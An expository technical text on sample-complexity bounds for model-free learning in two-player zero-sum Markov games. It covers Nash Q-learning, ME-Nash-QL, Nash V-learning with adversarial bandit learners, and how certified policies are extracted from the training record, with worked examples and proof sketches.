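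| Upper and lower estimate after the visit | 0.48, 0.32 | 0.89, 0.31 |

The min-player picks the column with the smaller lower estimate. Before the visit, this is the first column, and V⁺ in this state is 0.50. After the visit, it is the second column, and V⁺ rises to 0.89. The upper estimate at the start of the game still reflects the earlier values. If those were close to 0.5, the starting estimate is still near 0.5 when the next episode begins, ignoring the bonus at the first step. This is a correct upper bound on the game value, but the min-player concedes 0.6 under its new policy. Nash-VI would have recomputed the starting estimate from 0.89 before playing the policy.

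Bai and colleagues therefore assemble a separate certified policy from the policies used during training. This requires no more than the same order of episodes, but the learner must store a record that grows with K.

### Splitting the value to remove two factors of H

Nash Q-learning's bound has two extra factors of H. One comes from relying on the most recent visits, and the other comes from a bonus that ignores the variance of the next state's value. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) removes both with reference-advantage decomposition, a technique from single-agent learning.

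The idea is to split the expected value of the next state into two parts:

E[V⁺(s′)] = E[Vʳᵉᶠ(s′)] + E[V⁺(s′) − Vʳᵉᶠ(s′)]

The reference value Vʳᵉᶠ is an earlier version of V⁺ that is already close to V* and that the learner no longer changes. Because Vʳᵉᶠ is fixed, the learner can estimate its expectation from all t visits. The difference V⁺ − Vʳᵉᶠ keeps changing, so the learner has to estimate its expectation from recent visits only. But the difference is usually small, so a few visits are enough.

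Suppose H = 10 and the learner has visited an action pair 1,000 times. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the original bonus is √(H³/t) = 1. For the reference part, the variance averages at most about H per step over an episode, as in the analysis of Nash-VI, so the typical error is √(H/t) = 0.1. If the difference is at most about 1, estimating it from t/H recent visits also gives an error of √(H/t) = 0.1. Both errors are smaller than the original bonus by a factor of H. Because the number of episodes grows with the square of the error, this technique, called variance reduction, lowers the bound from H⁵ to H³.

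Feng and colleagues also replace the gradually shrinking step size with stages. The first stage for each combination of step, state and action pair lasts H visits, and each later stage is about 1 + 1/H times as long as the one before. With H = 10, the first four stages last 10, 11, 12 and 13 visits. At the end of a stage, the learner computes one upper estimate by the standard rule, using only that stage's visits, and another from the decomposition. The new Q⁺ is the smallest of these two estimates and the old Q⁺, so it never rises. Similarly, Q⁻ never falls.

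The difficulty is choosing the reference. A single learner sets V⁺(s) to the largest upper estimate among its actions. If none of these estimates rises, V⁺(s) can't rise, so the latest V⁺ is the smallest so far and makes the best reference. In a game, V⁺(s) is an average of Q⁺ under a CCE that also depends on Q⁻, so it can rise even when no entry of Q⁺ does. In the example above, it rose from 0.50 to 0.89 this way. A learner that used the latest value as its reference might fix the reference just after such a jump.

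Feng and colleagues solve this by storing, for each state and step, the pair of V⁺ and V⁻ with the smallest gap so far. In the example, the learner would keep 0.50 and 0.30, with a gap of 0.20, instead of 0.89 and 0.31, with a gap of 0.58. Since V* always lies between V⁺ and V⁻, a small gap means both are close to it.

Once a state has been visited N₀ times at a given step, the remembered pair becomes the reference. The threshold N₀ is of order SABH⁵ι/β², where β is the accuracy required of the reference. Feng and colleagues prove that, at any one step, the number of episodes with a gap larger than β is at most of this order, however long training lasts. A state visited N₀ times must therefore have had a gap of at most β at least once.

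The final bound is Õ(H³SAB/ε²) episodes, which matches the lower bound in H, S and ε but has AB in place of A + B. Like Nash Q-learning, the algorithm outputs a certified policy.

The Õ notation leaves out the threshold N₀, which can be large. Feng and colleagues set β to order 1/H, which makes N₀ of order SABH⁷ι. With 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions per player and ι = 35, N₀ is 3.5 trillion visits to a single state at a single step, ignoring constant factors.

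### ME-Nash-QL and its memory

ME-Nash-QL, the algorithm in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), fixes the reference much earlier. It combines the original Nash Q-learning update with an update based on a reference value. At each state, the reference follows V⁺ and V⁻ until the gap between them is first 1 or less, and then the learner freezes it. ME-Nash-QL also prevents jumps like the one from 0.50 to 0.89, because it replaces V⁺ only with a smaller number and V⁻ only with a larger one.

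The learner stores running averages instead of past data. It needs about twenty tables with HSAB entries each, so its memory is O(HSAB) and doesn't grow with training. In the example with 10 steps and 100 states, that is about 2 million numbers.

ME-Nash-QL, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, needs Õ(H³SAB/ε²) episodes, which matches the H³SAB/ε² of Feng and colleagues. Li and colleagues state the sample complexity as Õ(H⁴SAB/ε²) because they count single steps, and each episode has H steps. For the same reason, their comparison table lists the original Nash Q-learning with H⁶ instead of H⁵.

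Li and colleagues also say that ME-Nash-QL outputs an approximate equilibrium as a single Markov policy for each player, with no record of past policies. Their published proof does not establish this. It requires V⁺ to be at least V(†, ν), the max-player's value when best-responding to the min-player's current policy ν. The proof derives this bound by treating V⁺ as the average of Q⁺ under the current joint policy, but the algorithm sets V⁺ to the smaller of that average and the old V⁺.

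The two-column example shows how the inequality can fail. After the visit, the average of Q⁺ is 0.89, but V⁺ stays at 0.50 because the update keeps the smaller number. V⁻ rises to 0.31, so V⁺ − V⁻ is 0.19. The max-player can get 0.6 against the min-player's policy, so the Nash gap in that state is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is larger than 0.19. V⁺ is still an upper bound on the game value, because 0.50 and 0.89 are both above 0.4. The proof can't simply drop the rule of keeping the smaller number, because it also relies on V⁺ never rising.

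A certified policy built from the training record might still be safe at the same rate, but storing the record would cancel the memory savings.

### Burn-in cost

The full requirement for ME-Nash-QL, in steps and up to logarithmic factors, is

H⁴SAB/ε² + H⁷SAB/ε

The second term arises because the reference keeps changing early in training. It exceeds the first term unless ε is below 1/H³, which takes at least SABH¹⁰ steps. Theorists call this number of samples the burn-in cost, after which the first term determines the rate of the whole bound.

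The table compares the algorithms for H = 10, S = 100 and A = B = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. The burn-in formulas are the ones Li and colleagues list, except that the original Nash Q-learning has no separate burn-in because its H⁵ term is always the largest.

| Algorithm | Burn-in formula, in steps | Burn-in here, in steps | Bound at ε = 0.1, in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Q-learning | none | none | 10¹¹ |
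| Nash-VI | S³ABH⁴ | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ |
| Feng and colleagues | S⁶A⁴B⁴H²⁸ | 10⁴⁸ | 5 × 10²¹ |
| ME-Nash-QL | SABH¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹¹ |

At a million episodes per second, Nash-VI would finish its burn-in in 28 hours and ME-Nash-QL in about four months. The algorithm of Feng and colleagues would need far longer than the age of the universe. An algorithm may learn a good policy long before its burn-in ends, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the H³ rate until then.

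ME-Nash-QL has a smaller burn-in than Nash-VI only if S is larger than H³, which is 1,000 here. Li and colleagues say S is commonly this large and give the example of Go, with 2³⁶¹ states. That is more than 10¹⁰⁸, so no computer could store the tables these algorithms require.

Ignoring logarithms, the bound for ME-Nash-QL is no better than the one for the original Nash Q-learning at ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible total reward. With logarithms included, it is worse, because its terms contain the fourth and third powers of a logarithm, while the bound for Nash Q-learning contains only the first. If the logarithm is about 35, the cubed logarithm in the dominant term is more than 1,000 times as large as the logarithmic factor for Nash Q-learning.

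## Nash V-learning and the sum of the action counts

Nash-VI and Nash Q-learning keep a separate estimate for every pair of actions, so their bounds contain the product AB. Nash V-learning, which Bai and colleagues introduced alongside optimistic Nash Q-learning, keeps one value estimate per state and step, and each player learns only which of its own actions work well. The original version needs Õ(H⁶S(A + B)/ε²) episodes. Jin and colleagues later lowered this to Õ(H⁵S·max(A, B)/ε²), which matches the lower bound in S, A, B and ε but is larger by a factor of H².

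### Adversarial bandits

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among A actions and sees only the loss of the action it chose. In the adversarial version, the losses can change arbitrarily between rounds. An opponent who knows the learner's method may set them, as long as it does so before the learner draws its action. The learner's regret over T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. If losses are between 0 and 1, good algorithms keep the regret to order √(AT).

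One such method is follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL). As in Bai and Jin's method for one-step games, the learner divides each observed loss by the probability of the chosen action and records zero for the others. It then plays each action with probability proportional to exp(−η × its total estimated loss), where η is a step size. The expected regret is at most

log A/η + ηAT/2

The first term comes from starting with a uniform choice and shifting only gradually toward better actions. The second comes from noise in the estimates. An action with probability p has an estimated loss of up to 1/p, and the expected square of this estimate is also at most 1/p. Weighting this square by p gives at most 1 per action, or A in total. The best step size makes the two terms equal and gives a regret of √(2AT log A). With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 680, or 0.07 per round.

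This bound doesn't depend on the opponent's number of actions, because the opponent affects the learner only through the losses of the learner's own A actions.

In a one-step game, about (A + B)/ε² rounds are enough to bring the Nash gap down to about ε. When the two players' regrets over T rounds are added, the payoffs they received cancel, leaving T times the Nash gap of their average strategies. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) bounds the combined regret of the best bandit algorithms by a constant times √((A + B)T). Dividing by T shows that the gap is at most a constant times √((A + B)/T), which is about ε when T is about (A + B)/ε².

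Treating each whole policy as a single action would in principle turn a longer game into a bandit problem, but the regret would be too large to be useful. It grows with the square root of the number of policies, and a game with 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic Markov policies.

### One bandit learner per state and step

Nash V-learning runs a separate bandit learner for each player at every state and step, so a game with 10 steps and 100 states has 1,000 learners per player. Each learner chooses a single action and uses an estimate of the value of the rest of the episode.

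The max-player's version starts with a uniform policy and sets V⁺ₕ(s) to H + 1 − h, the most that the remaining steps can pay. When play reaches state s at step h, it does the following:

1. Draw an action a from μₕ(· | s), and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Add 1 to the number of visits to s at step h. Call the new count t.
3. Update the value estimate: V⁺ₕ(s) ← (1 − αₜ) V⁺ₕ(s) + αₜ ( r + V⁺ₕ₊₁(s′) + βₜ ), and cap it at H + 1 − h.
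4. Compute the loss (H − r − V⁺ₕ₊₁(s′))/H. Divide it by μₕ(a | s) + γₜ to get the estimated loss of action a, and set the estimated loss of every other action to zero.
5. For every action a′, update the running loss: Lₕ(s, a′) ← (1 − αₜ) Lₕ(s, a′) + αₜ × (estimated loss of a′).
6. Make μₕ(a′ | s) proportional to exp(−(ηₜ/αₜ) Lₕ(s, a′)).

Nash V-learning uses the same step size as Nash Q-learning, αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t). In the version by Jin and colleagues, the bonus is βₜ = c√(H³Aι/t), and ηₜ and γₜ both equal √(H log A/(At)). The min-player's version is symmetric. It keeps a lower estimate V⁻, subtracts its bonus, treats high rewards as losses, and replaces A with B.

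For example, suppose H = 10, the max-player has 4 actions, and this is the 10,000th visit. The reward is 1 and V⁺ₕ₊₁(s′) is 6, so the loss is (10 − 1 − 6)/10 = 0.3. If the player chose this action with probability 0.25, dividing the loss by 0.25 would give an estimate of 1.2. Adding γₜ, about 0.019, to the denominator lowers the estimate to 1.12.

Adding γₜ makes the estimates slightly too low on average, but it prevents very large ones. If the action had a probability of 0.001, the estimate would be about 15 instead of 300. Without γₜ, a single unlucky draw could distort the policy for a long time, and the regret bound might hold only on average and not with high probability.

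The policy puts more probability on actions with lower running losses as visits accumulate. If the running losses of two actions differ by 0.2, the one with the lower loss is about 1.5 times as likely as the other after 100 visits and about 30 times as likely after 10,000.

The bonus at state s raises V⁺ₕ(s), which lowers the loss of actions at step h − 1 that lead to s. Players therefore seek out rarely visited states. The bonus doesn't affect the choice of action at s itself, where players try different actions because their policies are random.

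V-learning needs adversarial bandit learners, even though both players cooperate in training, because the loss of an action changes as the other player's policy and V⁺ₕ₊₁ change. It computes the losses from the current V⁺ₕ₊₁, and the regret guarantee holds however those losses change. It therefore doesn't need the unbiased estimates of later payoffs that Bai and Jin lacked.

### Why the regret has to be weighted

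After t visits, V⁺ₕ(s) is a weighted average of t targets, each of the form r + V⁺ₕ₊₁(s′) + β. As in Nash Q-learning, more recent targets have larger weights.

For V⁺ₕ(s) to be a valid upper estimate, it must be at least as large as the value a best-responding max-player could earn. Nash Q-learning can check this by comparing the entries of its Q-table. V-learning has no Q-table, so it relies on the bandit guarantee that the player's average payoff is close to that of the best fixed action. This guarantee must use the same weights as the value estimate.

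An example shows how ordinary regret can mislead. With H = 10 and 100 visits, the last 10 visits have about two thirds of the weight. Suppose two actions would have produced these targets:

| | First 90 visits | Last 10 visits | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 6 | 2 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Action 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

A player who always chose action 1 would have no ordinary regret, but its value estimate before the bonus would be 3.3, while action 2 would have earned 4.3 under the same weights.

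Step 5 of the algorithm avoids this problem by using αₜ for the losses too. Jin and colleagues prove that with losses between 0 and 1, the weighted regret after t visits is at most 10√(HA log(A/δ)/t) with probability at least 1 − δ. An ordinary average regret would be of order √(A/t). The weights increase the bound by a factor of √H because they reduce the effective number of visits to about t/H.

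The bonus has to cover this regret and the sampling error in the targets. Multiplying the regret by H to convert losses back to rewards gives √(H³A/t), up to logarithmic factors. The sampling error is only of order √(H³/t), so the regret determines the size of the bonus. Jin and colleagues work backward from the last step to show that V⁺ₕ(s) is at least the value of a best response to a weighted mixture of the min-player's past policies.

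The bound concerns past policies because the estimate can lag far behind the current policy. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a state that is visited in every episode. The opponent causes no loss in that state for the first K − K^(2/3) of K episodes, then a loss of 1 in each remaining episode. With a million episodes, the loss is 1 in each of the last 10,000, but a plain running average never exceeds 0.01. Over those 10,000 episodes, the running averages add up to about 50, while the actual losses add up to 10,000.

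In self-play, the lag does not harm the final output, because V-learning's certified policy replays past policies in the same proportions used in the value estimate.

*On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents stage-based V-learning, a variant that does not need weighted regret bounds, which are less common than ordinary ones. The learner divides the visits to each state and step into stages of growing length, as in Feng and colleagues' version of Q-learning. It runs a fresh bandit algorithm in each stage and updates the value only at the end, using a plain average over that stage, so an ordinary regret bound is enough. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) calls this method epoch V-learning and describes it as simpler than the original design.

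### How the product becomes a sum

The V-learning bonus contains a factor of √A that the Nash Q-learning bonus lacks. But the V-learning bonus shrinks with every visit to the state, whichever actions the players choose, whereas the Nash Q-learning bonus for an action pair shrinks only when the players choose that pair.

Suppose the players have visited a state 10,000 times at some step and spread their choices evenly over all action pairs. With H = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bonuses are:

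| Actions per player | Visits per action pair | Nash Q-learning, √(H³/visits per pair) | V-learning, √(H³A/10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 31.6 | 3.2 |

With 100 actions per player, Nash Q-learning's estimate is still uninformative because its bonus is larger than the greatest possible total reward, while V-learning has already narrowed its estimate.

The episode bound comes from adding up the bonuses, which are of order √(H³A/t) at the t-th visit to a state. At each step, K episodes contain K visits spread over S states, so the 1/√t terms sum to at most 2√(SK) and the bonuses sum to order √(H³SAK). Errors carried back through the episode grow by less than a factor of e, so the total over H steps is of order √(H⁵SAK). Dividing by K gives an average error of order √(H⁵SA/K) for the max-player. The min-player's error has B in place of A. Both errors fall to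 ε after Õ(H⁵S·max(A, B)/ε²) episodes.

### Learning without seeing the opponent's actions

The max-player's update uses only its own action, the reward and the states. The opponent's action affects the reward and the next state, but the max-player doesn't need to observe it. Each player can therefore run its half of V-learning separately, without sharing estimates or knowing how many actions the other has. Nash-VI and Nash Q-learning instead need one program that has access to both actions and draws them jointly from a CCE.

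This also makes each update cheaper. V-learning doesn't solve a linear program, and each player only adjusts one value and the probabilities of its own actions. With 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions per player, each player stores 1,000 values and two tables of 10,000 numbers, one for the policy and one for the running losses. Each Q-table in Nash Q-learning has 100,000 entries. (Producing a certified policy also requires a record of the policies used in training, although a variant called monotonic V-learning can output a Markov policy instead.)

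The approach extends to more than two players. Ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, but Jin and colleagues find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) in a number of episodes that depends on the largest number of actions any one player has, which is ten. Finding a Nash equilibrium in such games remains computationally hard unless the games have special structure.

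The bound requires both players to run V-learning, so it doesn't guarantee that a player running it alone will find an equilibrium against an arbitrary opponent.

### The step size that removed one factor of H

The original algorithm by Bai and colleagues has the same structure, but its bonus is c√(H⁴Aι/t), which is √H times larger. This adds a factor of H to the number of episodes. The bonus is larger because of how they tuned the bandit learner.

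"Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play" sets the step size ηₜ to √(log A/(At)) and applies it to losses between 0 and H. Jin and colleagues divide the losses by H and use √(H log A/(At)), which is equivalent to a step size smaller by a factor of √H on the original losses.

A smaller step size is better here because of the two costs in the regret bound. For losses between 0 and 1, the weighted regret contains a cost of shifting slowly, αₜ log A/ηₜ, and a cost of noise, of order Aηₜ. Ignoring logarithms, they compare as follows:

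| | Cost of shifting slowly | Cost of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original step size | √(A/t) | √(H²A/t) |
| Later step size | √(HA/t) | √(HA/t) |

The original step size would be about right for an ordinary average of losses between 0 and 1, but it is too sensitive to noise when losses can be as large as H and the weights favor recent visits. The later step size balances two terms in the regret bound, reducing the larger from √(H²A/t) to √(HA/t). The change to γₜ balances two other terms in the same way.

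The choice of bandit algorithm also affects the sample complexity. Jin and colleagues report that Mao and Başar, working independently, combined V-learning with stabilized online mirror descent and obtained a sample complexity for an approximate CCE that scales with H⁶ rather than H⁵.

### Where the remaining H² comes from

Matching the lower bound would require a bonus of order √(HA/t), smaller than the current √(H³A/t) by a factor of H. A factor of √H in this gap comes from the weights, as in Nash Q-learning.

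The other √H comes from allowing the value of the next state to vary over its whole range at every step, which Nash-VI avoids with variance-based bonuses. Jin and colleagues suggest that a first-order regret bound, which is smaller when the actual losses are small, could remove this factor for V-learning. Li and colleagues' Q-FTRL algorithm, which uses a simulator, already combines bandit learning with variance-based bonuses and has the optimal dependence on H.

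Reference values removed both extra factors from Nash Q-learning, but they are harder to use in V-learning because it pools visits with different actions. The expected reference value of the next state then depends on both players' policies, which keep changing, so old visits don't provide an estimate of its current value.

### Comparison with Nash-VI

Nash-VI has a leading term of H³SAB/ε², so V-learning's leading term is smaller when both A and B exceed H². The table gives the leading terms for H = 10 and S = 100, omitting constants, logarithms and the factor 1/ε².

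| A | B | Lower bound | Nash-VI | Nash V-learning, H⁶ version | V-learning, H⁵ version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 × 10⁶ | 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁹ | 10⁸ |
| 100 | 100 | 2 × 10⁷ | 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 × 10⁸ | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ |

With 10 actions per player, Nash-VI needs a tenth as many episodes as the H⁵ version of V-learning. With 100 actions each, the two need the same number, and with 1,000 each, V-learning needs a tenth as many as Nash-VI. V-learning doesn't gain on Nash-VI when only one player has a large action set. If the min-player has 10 actions, Nash-VI needs a tenth as many episodes as V-learning however many actions the max-player has.

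These comparisons hold only when ε is very small, because the Nash-VI bound has a second term of H³S²ABι²/ε. V-learning's proof also has an extra term, but only of order H²S/ε. At ε = 0.1, with 10 actions per player and ι around 35, the full bound is about 1.2 × 10¹³ episodes for Nash-VI and about 3.5 × 10¹¹ for V-learning, roughly 35 times fewer. Nash-VI has the smaller bound in this game only when ε is below about 0.003, where the total reward can be as high as 10. The unspecified constants could raise or lower this threshold considerably.

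### Results since 2021

As of November 2026, no result appears to have reduced the bound for episodic play below H⁵ while keeping the dependence on A + B. In their survey of that month, Chen and colleagues still describe V-learning's dependence on the horizon as suboptimal. ME-Nash-QL, which Li and colleagues compare with V-learning, has the H³ rate but still depends on the product AB.

*Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023) gives a different algorithm that needs only ordinary regret bounds. The algorithm finds an ε-approximate CCE made of Markov policies in Õ(H⁶S²·max(A, B)/ε²) episodes. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two players' marginal policies have a Nash gap of at most 2ε. The episode bound is HS times that of V-learning, but the Markov policies are simpler than V-learning's output.

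Extra information about the opponents hasn't improved the worst-case rate either. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) studies games in which a player's reward depends on its own action and on a total over the other players, such as their electricity demand. A player who sees that total can work out what reward each of its actions would have earned, but it observes the next state only for the action it chose, so it still has to estimate the future part of the loss. The paper's stage-based version of V-learning has tighter regret bounds when the totals are predictable, but its bound for finding an approximate CCE still grows with H⁵ and the largest action count.

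## Extracting a max-player policy from the learning record

Nash Q-learning and Nash V-learning finish with close bounds on the game value and a long record of the policies they used in training, but none of those policies has a guarantee. Bai and colleagues use the record to construct a policy that does. At each step of a new game, the max-player samples a past episode, with the same weights the algorithm used to compute its value estimates, and acts by that episode's policy. This certified policy requires no further training, but the player has to store the record. A later variant of V-learning needs only one Markov policy per player.

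### Why the last policy and a simple average can fail

The earlier example of two rounds of matching pennies has a game value of 1. Suppose the max-player's record from V-learning alternates between a policy that plays heads in both rounds and one that plays tails in both. This exaggerates how bandit learners' policies often keep shifting in response to each other. The last policy guarantees the max-player nothing, and a uniform mixture of whole policies guarantees only 1/2.

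The earlier conversion from regret to a policy used this uniform mixture, but it works only if the policies played in training have a small Nash gap on average, which Nash Q-learning and V-learning don't guarantee.

A uniform mixture would also be safe if each player's algorithm had low regret against any opponent, measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight, because the sum of the two regrets would bound the gap. However, Bai and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve such regret in every Markov game, assuming that learning parity with noise is as hard as cryptographers believe.

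Averaging the policy tables entry by entry happens to work for the pennies record, because it gives a fair coin in each round. But in the earlier two-step game, the same kind of averaging turned two optimal responses into a poor one.

Another way to fix the pennies record is to take the second round's policy from a different episode than the first round's. The opponent then learns almost nothing from the first round. The certified policy does this, using weights from the learning rule.

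### The learning weights

Both algorithms update an estimate by moving it a fraction αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t) of the way toward a new target. After t visits, the target from visit i has weight

αₜⁱ = αᵢ (1 − αᵢ₊₁)(1 − αᵢ₊₂) ⋯ (1 − αₜ)

because each later update shrinks it. With H = 2, the first three step sizes are 1, 3/4 and 3/5, so after three visits the weights are:

| Visit | Calculation | Weight |
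|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1/4 × 2/5 | 1/10 |
| 2 | 3/4 × 2/5 | 3/10 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 6/10 |

The first step size is 1, so the first update overwrites the initial estimate and leaves it with no weight. The weights on past visits therefore add up to 1, and a player can use them as probabilities for drawing one of those visits.

In the pennies game, suppose the max-player draws the second round's policy from 100 past visits with these weights. The side shown at the latest visit comes up with probability 0.507 and the other side with probability 0.493, so an opponent who remembers the first round gains almost nothing.

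### Replaying Nash Q-learning

The max-player's certified policy for Nash Q-learning works as follows:

1. Before the game, draw an episode number k uniformly from 1 to K, and keep it secret.
2. At step h, observe the state s and draw an action a from μₕᵏ(· | s), the max-player's half of the joint policy at the start of episode k.
3. Observe the min-player's action b. Let t be the number of times that training had reached (s, a, b) at step h before episode k.
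4. Draw one of these t visits, choosing visit i with probability αₜⁱ.
5. Replace k with the number of the episode in which that visit took place, and go to the next step.

The min-player's certified policy is symmetric, and it makes its own draws.

The following invented log is for the earlier two-step game, in which matching actions lead to x and different actions lead to y. The last three columns give the probability that the max-player's policy assigns to the first row at the start of each episode.

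| Episode | Actions at step 1 (max, min) | State at step 2 | At the start | At x | At y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | y | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | x | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | y | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1, 1 | x | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 2, 2 | x | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Suppose the max-player draws k = 6. It chooses the first row with probability 0.4. Suppose it chooses that row and the min-player picks the first column. Before episode 6, this pair of actions had occurred in episodes 1, 3 and 5, so the max-player draws one of those episodes, with probabilities 1/10, 3/10 and 6/10. Suppose it draws episode 3. Play has moved to x, where the policy of episode 3 chooses the first row with probability 0.7.

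The opponent doesn't know which episode the player drew, so from the opponent's side, the player chooses the first row at x with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.5.

### Replaying V-learning

V-learning has no estimates for action pairs, so its certified policy draws a past visit to the state before it acts:

1. Before the game, draw an episode number k uniformly from 1 to K, and keep it secret.
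2. At step h, observe the state s. Let t be the number of times that training had reached s at step h before episode k.
3. Draw visit i with probability αₜⁱ, and replace k with the number of that visit's episode.
4. Draw an action from μₕᵏ(· | s), using the new k, and go to the next step.

As in training, the max-player never has to see the opponent's actions.

To apply this version to the same log, suppose the max-player draws k = 4. Before episode 4, training had visited the starting state in episodes 1, 2 and 3, so the probabilities of drawing them are again 1/10, 3/10 and 6/10. If the player draws episode 3, it chooses the first row with probability 0.5. If play then moves to y, the player must draw episode 2, because that is the only episode before episode 3 in which training had reached y. It again chooses the first row with probability 0.5.

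Nash Q-learning and V-learning draw and act in different orders because they estimate values differently. In Nash Q-learning, V⁻ₕ(s) is an average of Q⁻ₕ under the current joint policy, and only the Q-values are computed from earlier visits. The player therefore acts by the current policy and then draws an earlier visit. In V-learning, V⁻ₕ(s) is an average over past visits, each made under the policy the player was using at the time, so the player draws a visit first and then acts by the policy from that visit. Jin and colleagues note that, without the bonuses, V-learning's estimate at the starting state would be a random estimate of the replayed policy's value.

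In both versions, k falls every time the player draws a visit. If training visits a state at an even rate and H = 10, each draw multiplies k by about 11/12 on average, so after ten draws k averages about 42% of its starting value. Since the starting value is uniform, V-learning's certified policy plays its last step with a policy from, on average, about a fifth of the way through training.

### Why the certified policy is safe

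Let μ̂ₕᵏ be the max-player's certified play from step h onward when it holds episode number k. With high probability, the following holds for every state, step and episode:

V⁻ₕᵏ(s) ≤ Vₕ(s; μ̂ₕᵏ, †)

The left side is the lower estimate at the start of episode k. The right side is the value of the certified policy from s against a best-responding opponent, who may use memory. The proof works backward from the last step and is given below for Nash Q-learning.

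At step H, the certified policy is the policy of episode k. Every entry of Q⁻ is an average of observed rewards minus bonuses, so it is at most the true reward. Because the joint policy is a CCE, V⁻ is at most the average of Q⁻ in any fixed column when the max-player draws its row from μᵏ. The max-player's expected reward is therefore at least V⁻ against every column.

Now suppose the inequality holds at step h + 1. If training had reached (s, a, b) t times before episode k, then

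Q⁻ₕ(s, a, b) = Σᵢ αₜⁱ ( r + V⁻ₕ₊₁(s′ᵢ) − βᵢ )

where s′ᵢ is the next state at visit i, and V⁻ₕ₊₁ is the lower estimate from the start of that visit's episode. By assumption, each V⁻ₕ₊₁(s′ᵢ) is at most what the certified play from that episode would earn from s′ᵢ. The bonuses cover the difference between the states that happened to come up and the true average over next states. So Q⁻ₕ(s, a, b) is at most r plus the weighted average, over the t visits, of what each of these continuations earns against its own best response.

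The real opponent doesn't know which visit the max-player drew, so it can't do better than an opponent who does. In the first trace, an opponent who knew the draw could hold the max-player at x to 0.5, 0.3 or 0.4, which averages 0.38 with weights 1/10, 3/10 and 6/10. Without that knowledge, the opponent faces a max-player who plays the first row with probability 0.5, and it can't push the payoff below 0.5. The lower estimate must allow for the 0.38, even though the policy guarantees 0.5.

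This argument also covers opponents with memory, who can use past actions as clues to the max-player's secret draw. Jin and colleagues point out that the usual Bellman equation for best responses therefore doesn't apply directly. But an opponent who is told the drawn episode at each step gains nothing from past actions, so the step-by-step calculation is valid for that opponent.

The CCE condition again implies that V⁻ₕ(s) is at most the average of Q⁻ₕ in any column, and hence at most the value of the certified play. This completes the step.

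The continuation for visit i uses only policies from before that visit's episode ended, and its value at step h + 1 is already fixed when the environment draws s′ᵢ. If the player always continued with its newest policies, those policies would depend on s′ᵢ, and the bonuses might not cover the error.

For V-learning, the regret guarantee of the min-player's bandit learner replaces the CCE condition. It ensures that the payoffs at state s, averaged with the learning weights, were almost as low as the best single column could have made them against the max-player's past policies. The min-player's bonus covers the difference and the sampling error. So if V⁻ is high, those policies would have done well against every column, and the rest of the argument is the same. The max-player's guarantee therefore depends on the min-player having low regret during training.

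At the start of the game, the max-player draws k uniformly, so it earns at least the average of V⁻₁ᵏ(s₁) over all K episodes. By the same proof with the players swapped, the min-player's certified policy concedes at most the average of V⁺₁ᵏ(s₁). Therefore

Nash gap ≤ (1/K) Σₖ [ V⁺₁ᵏ(s₁) − V⁻₁ᵏ(s₁) ]

The algorithms' own analyses already bound this average distance, so extracting the policy adds nothing to their episode counts.

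The inequality holds for each k separately, so instead of drawing an episode uniformly, the players could always start from the one with the smallest distance, which is at most the average. With V-learning, they would have to share their estimates to find that episode, since each player keeps only one of the two.

### States and actions the record lacks

Sometimes t is zero. In the V-learning trace, this happens if the player draws episode 1 at the first step, because no earlier visit to x or y exists. In Nash Q-learning, it can happen when the opponent chooses an action that training had never tried at that point.

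The pseudocode of Bai and colleagues doesn't specify what to do then, but any play is acceptable, such as choosing actions uniformly for the rest of the game. The lower estimate is still at its initial value of 0, and no policy can earn less than 0. The upper estimate is still at the maximum, and the min-player can't lose more than that.

An opponent can't exploit this to break the guarantee. If the min-player had an untried column in some state, Q⁻ would be 0 for every row in that column, so V⁻ for that state would also be 0. The distance between the estimates would then be large, and the bound on the gap already includes that distance.

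These gaps in the record also have little effect on the number of episodes. The analysis of Nash Q-learning already accounts for them with the term HSAB, and the analysis of V-learning uses HS instead. Over all the steps, this term adds at most eH²SAB/K to the average distance in Nash Q-learning, which equals eε²/H³ when K is H⁵SAB/ε². For H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is less than 0.00003.

### Why the record keeps growing

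The certified policy is a general policy, because its action probabilities depend on more than the current state and step. In the Nash Q-learning trace with k = 6, the player reached x after both players chose their first action, and it had three past visits to draw from. If both had chosen their second action, they would also have reached x, but with no past visits to draw from. The player has to remember k, which depends on its secret draws and on the path of play.

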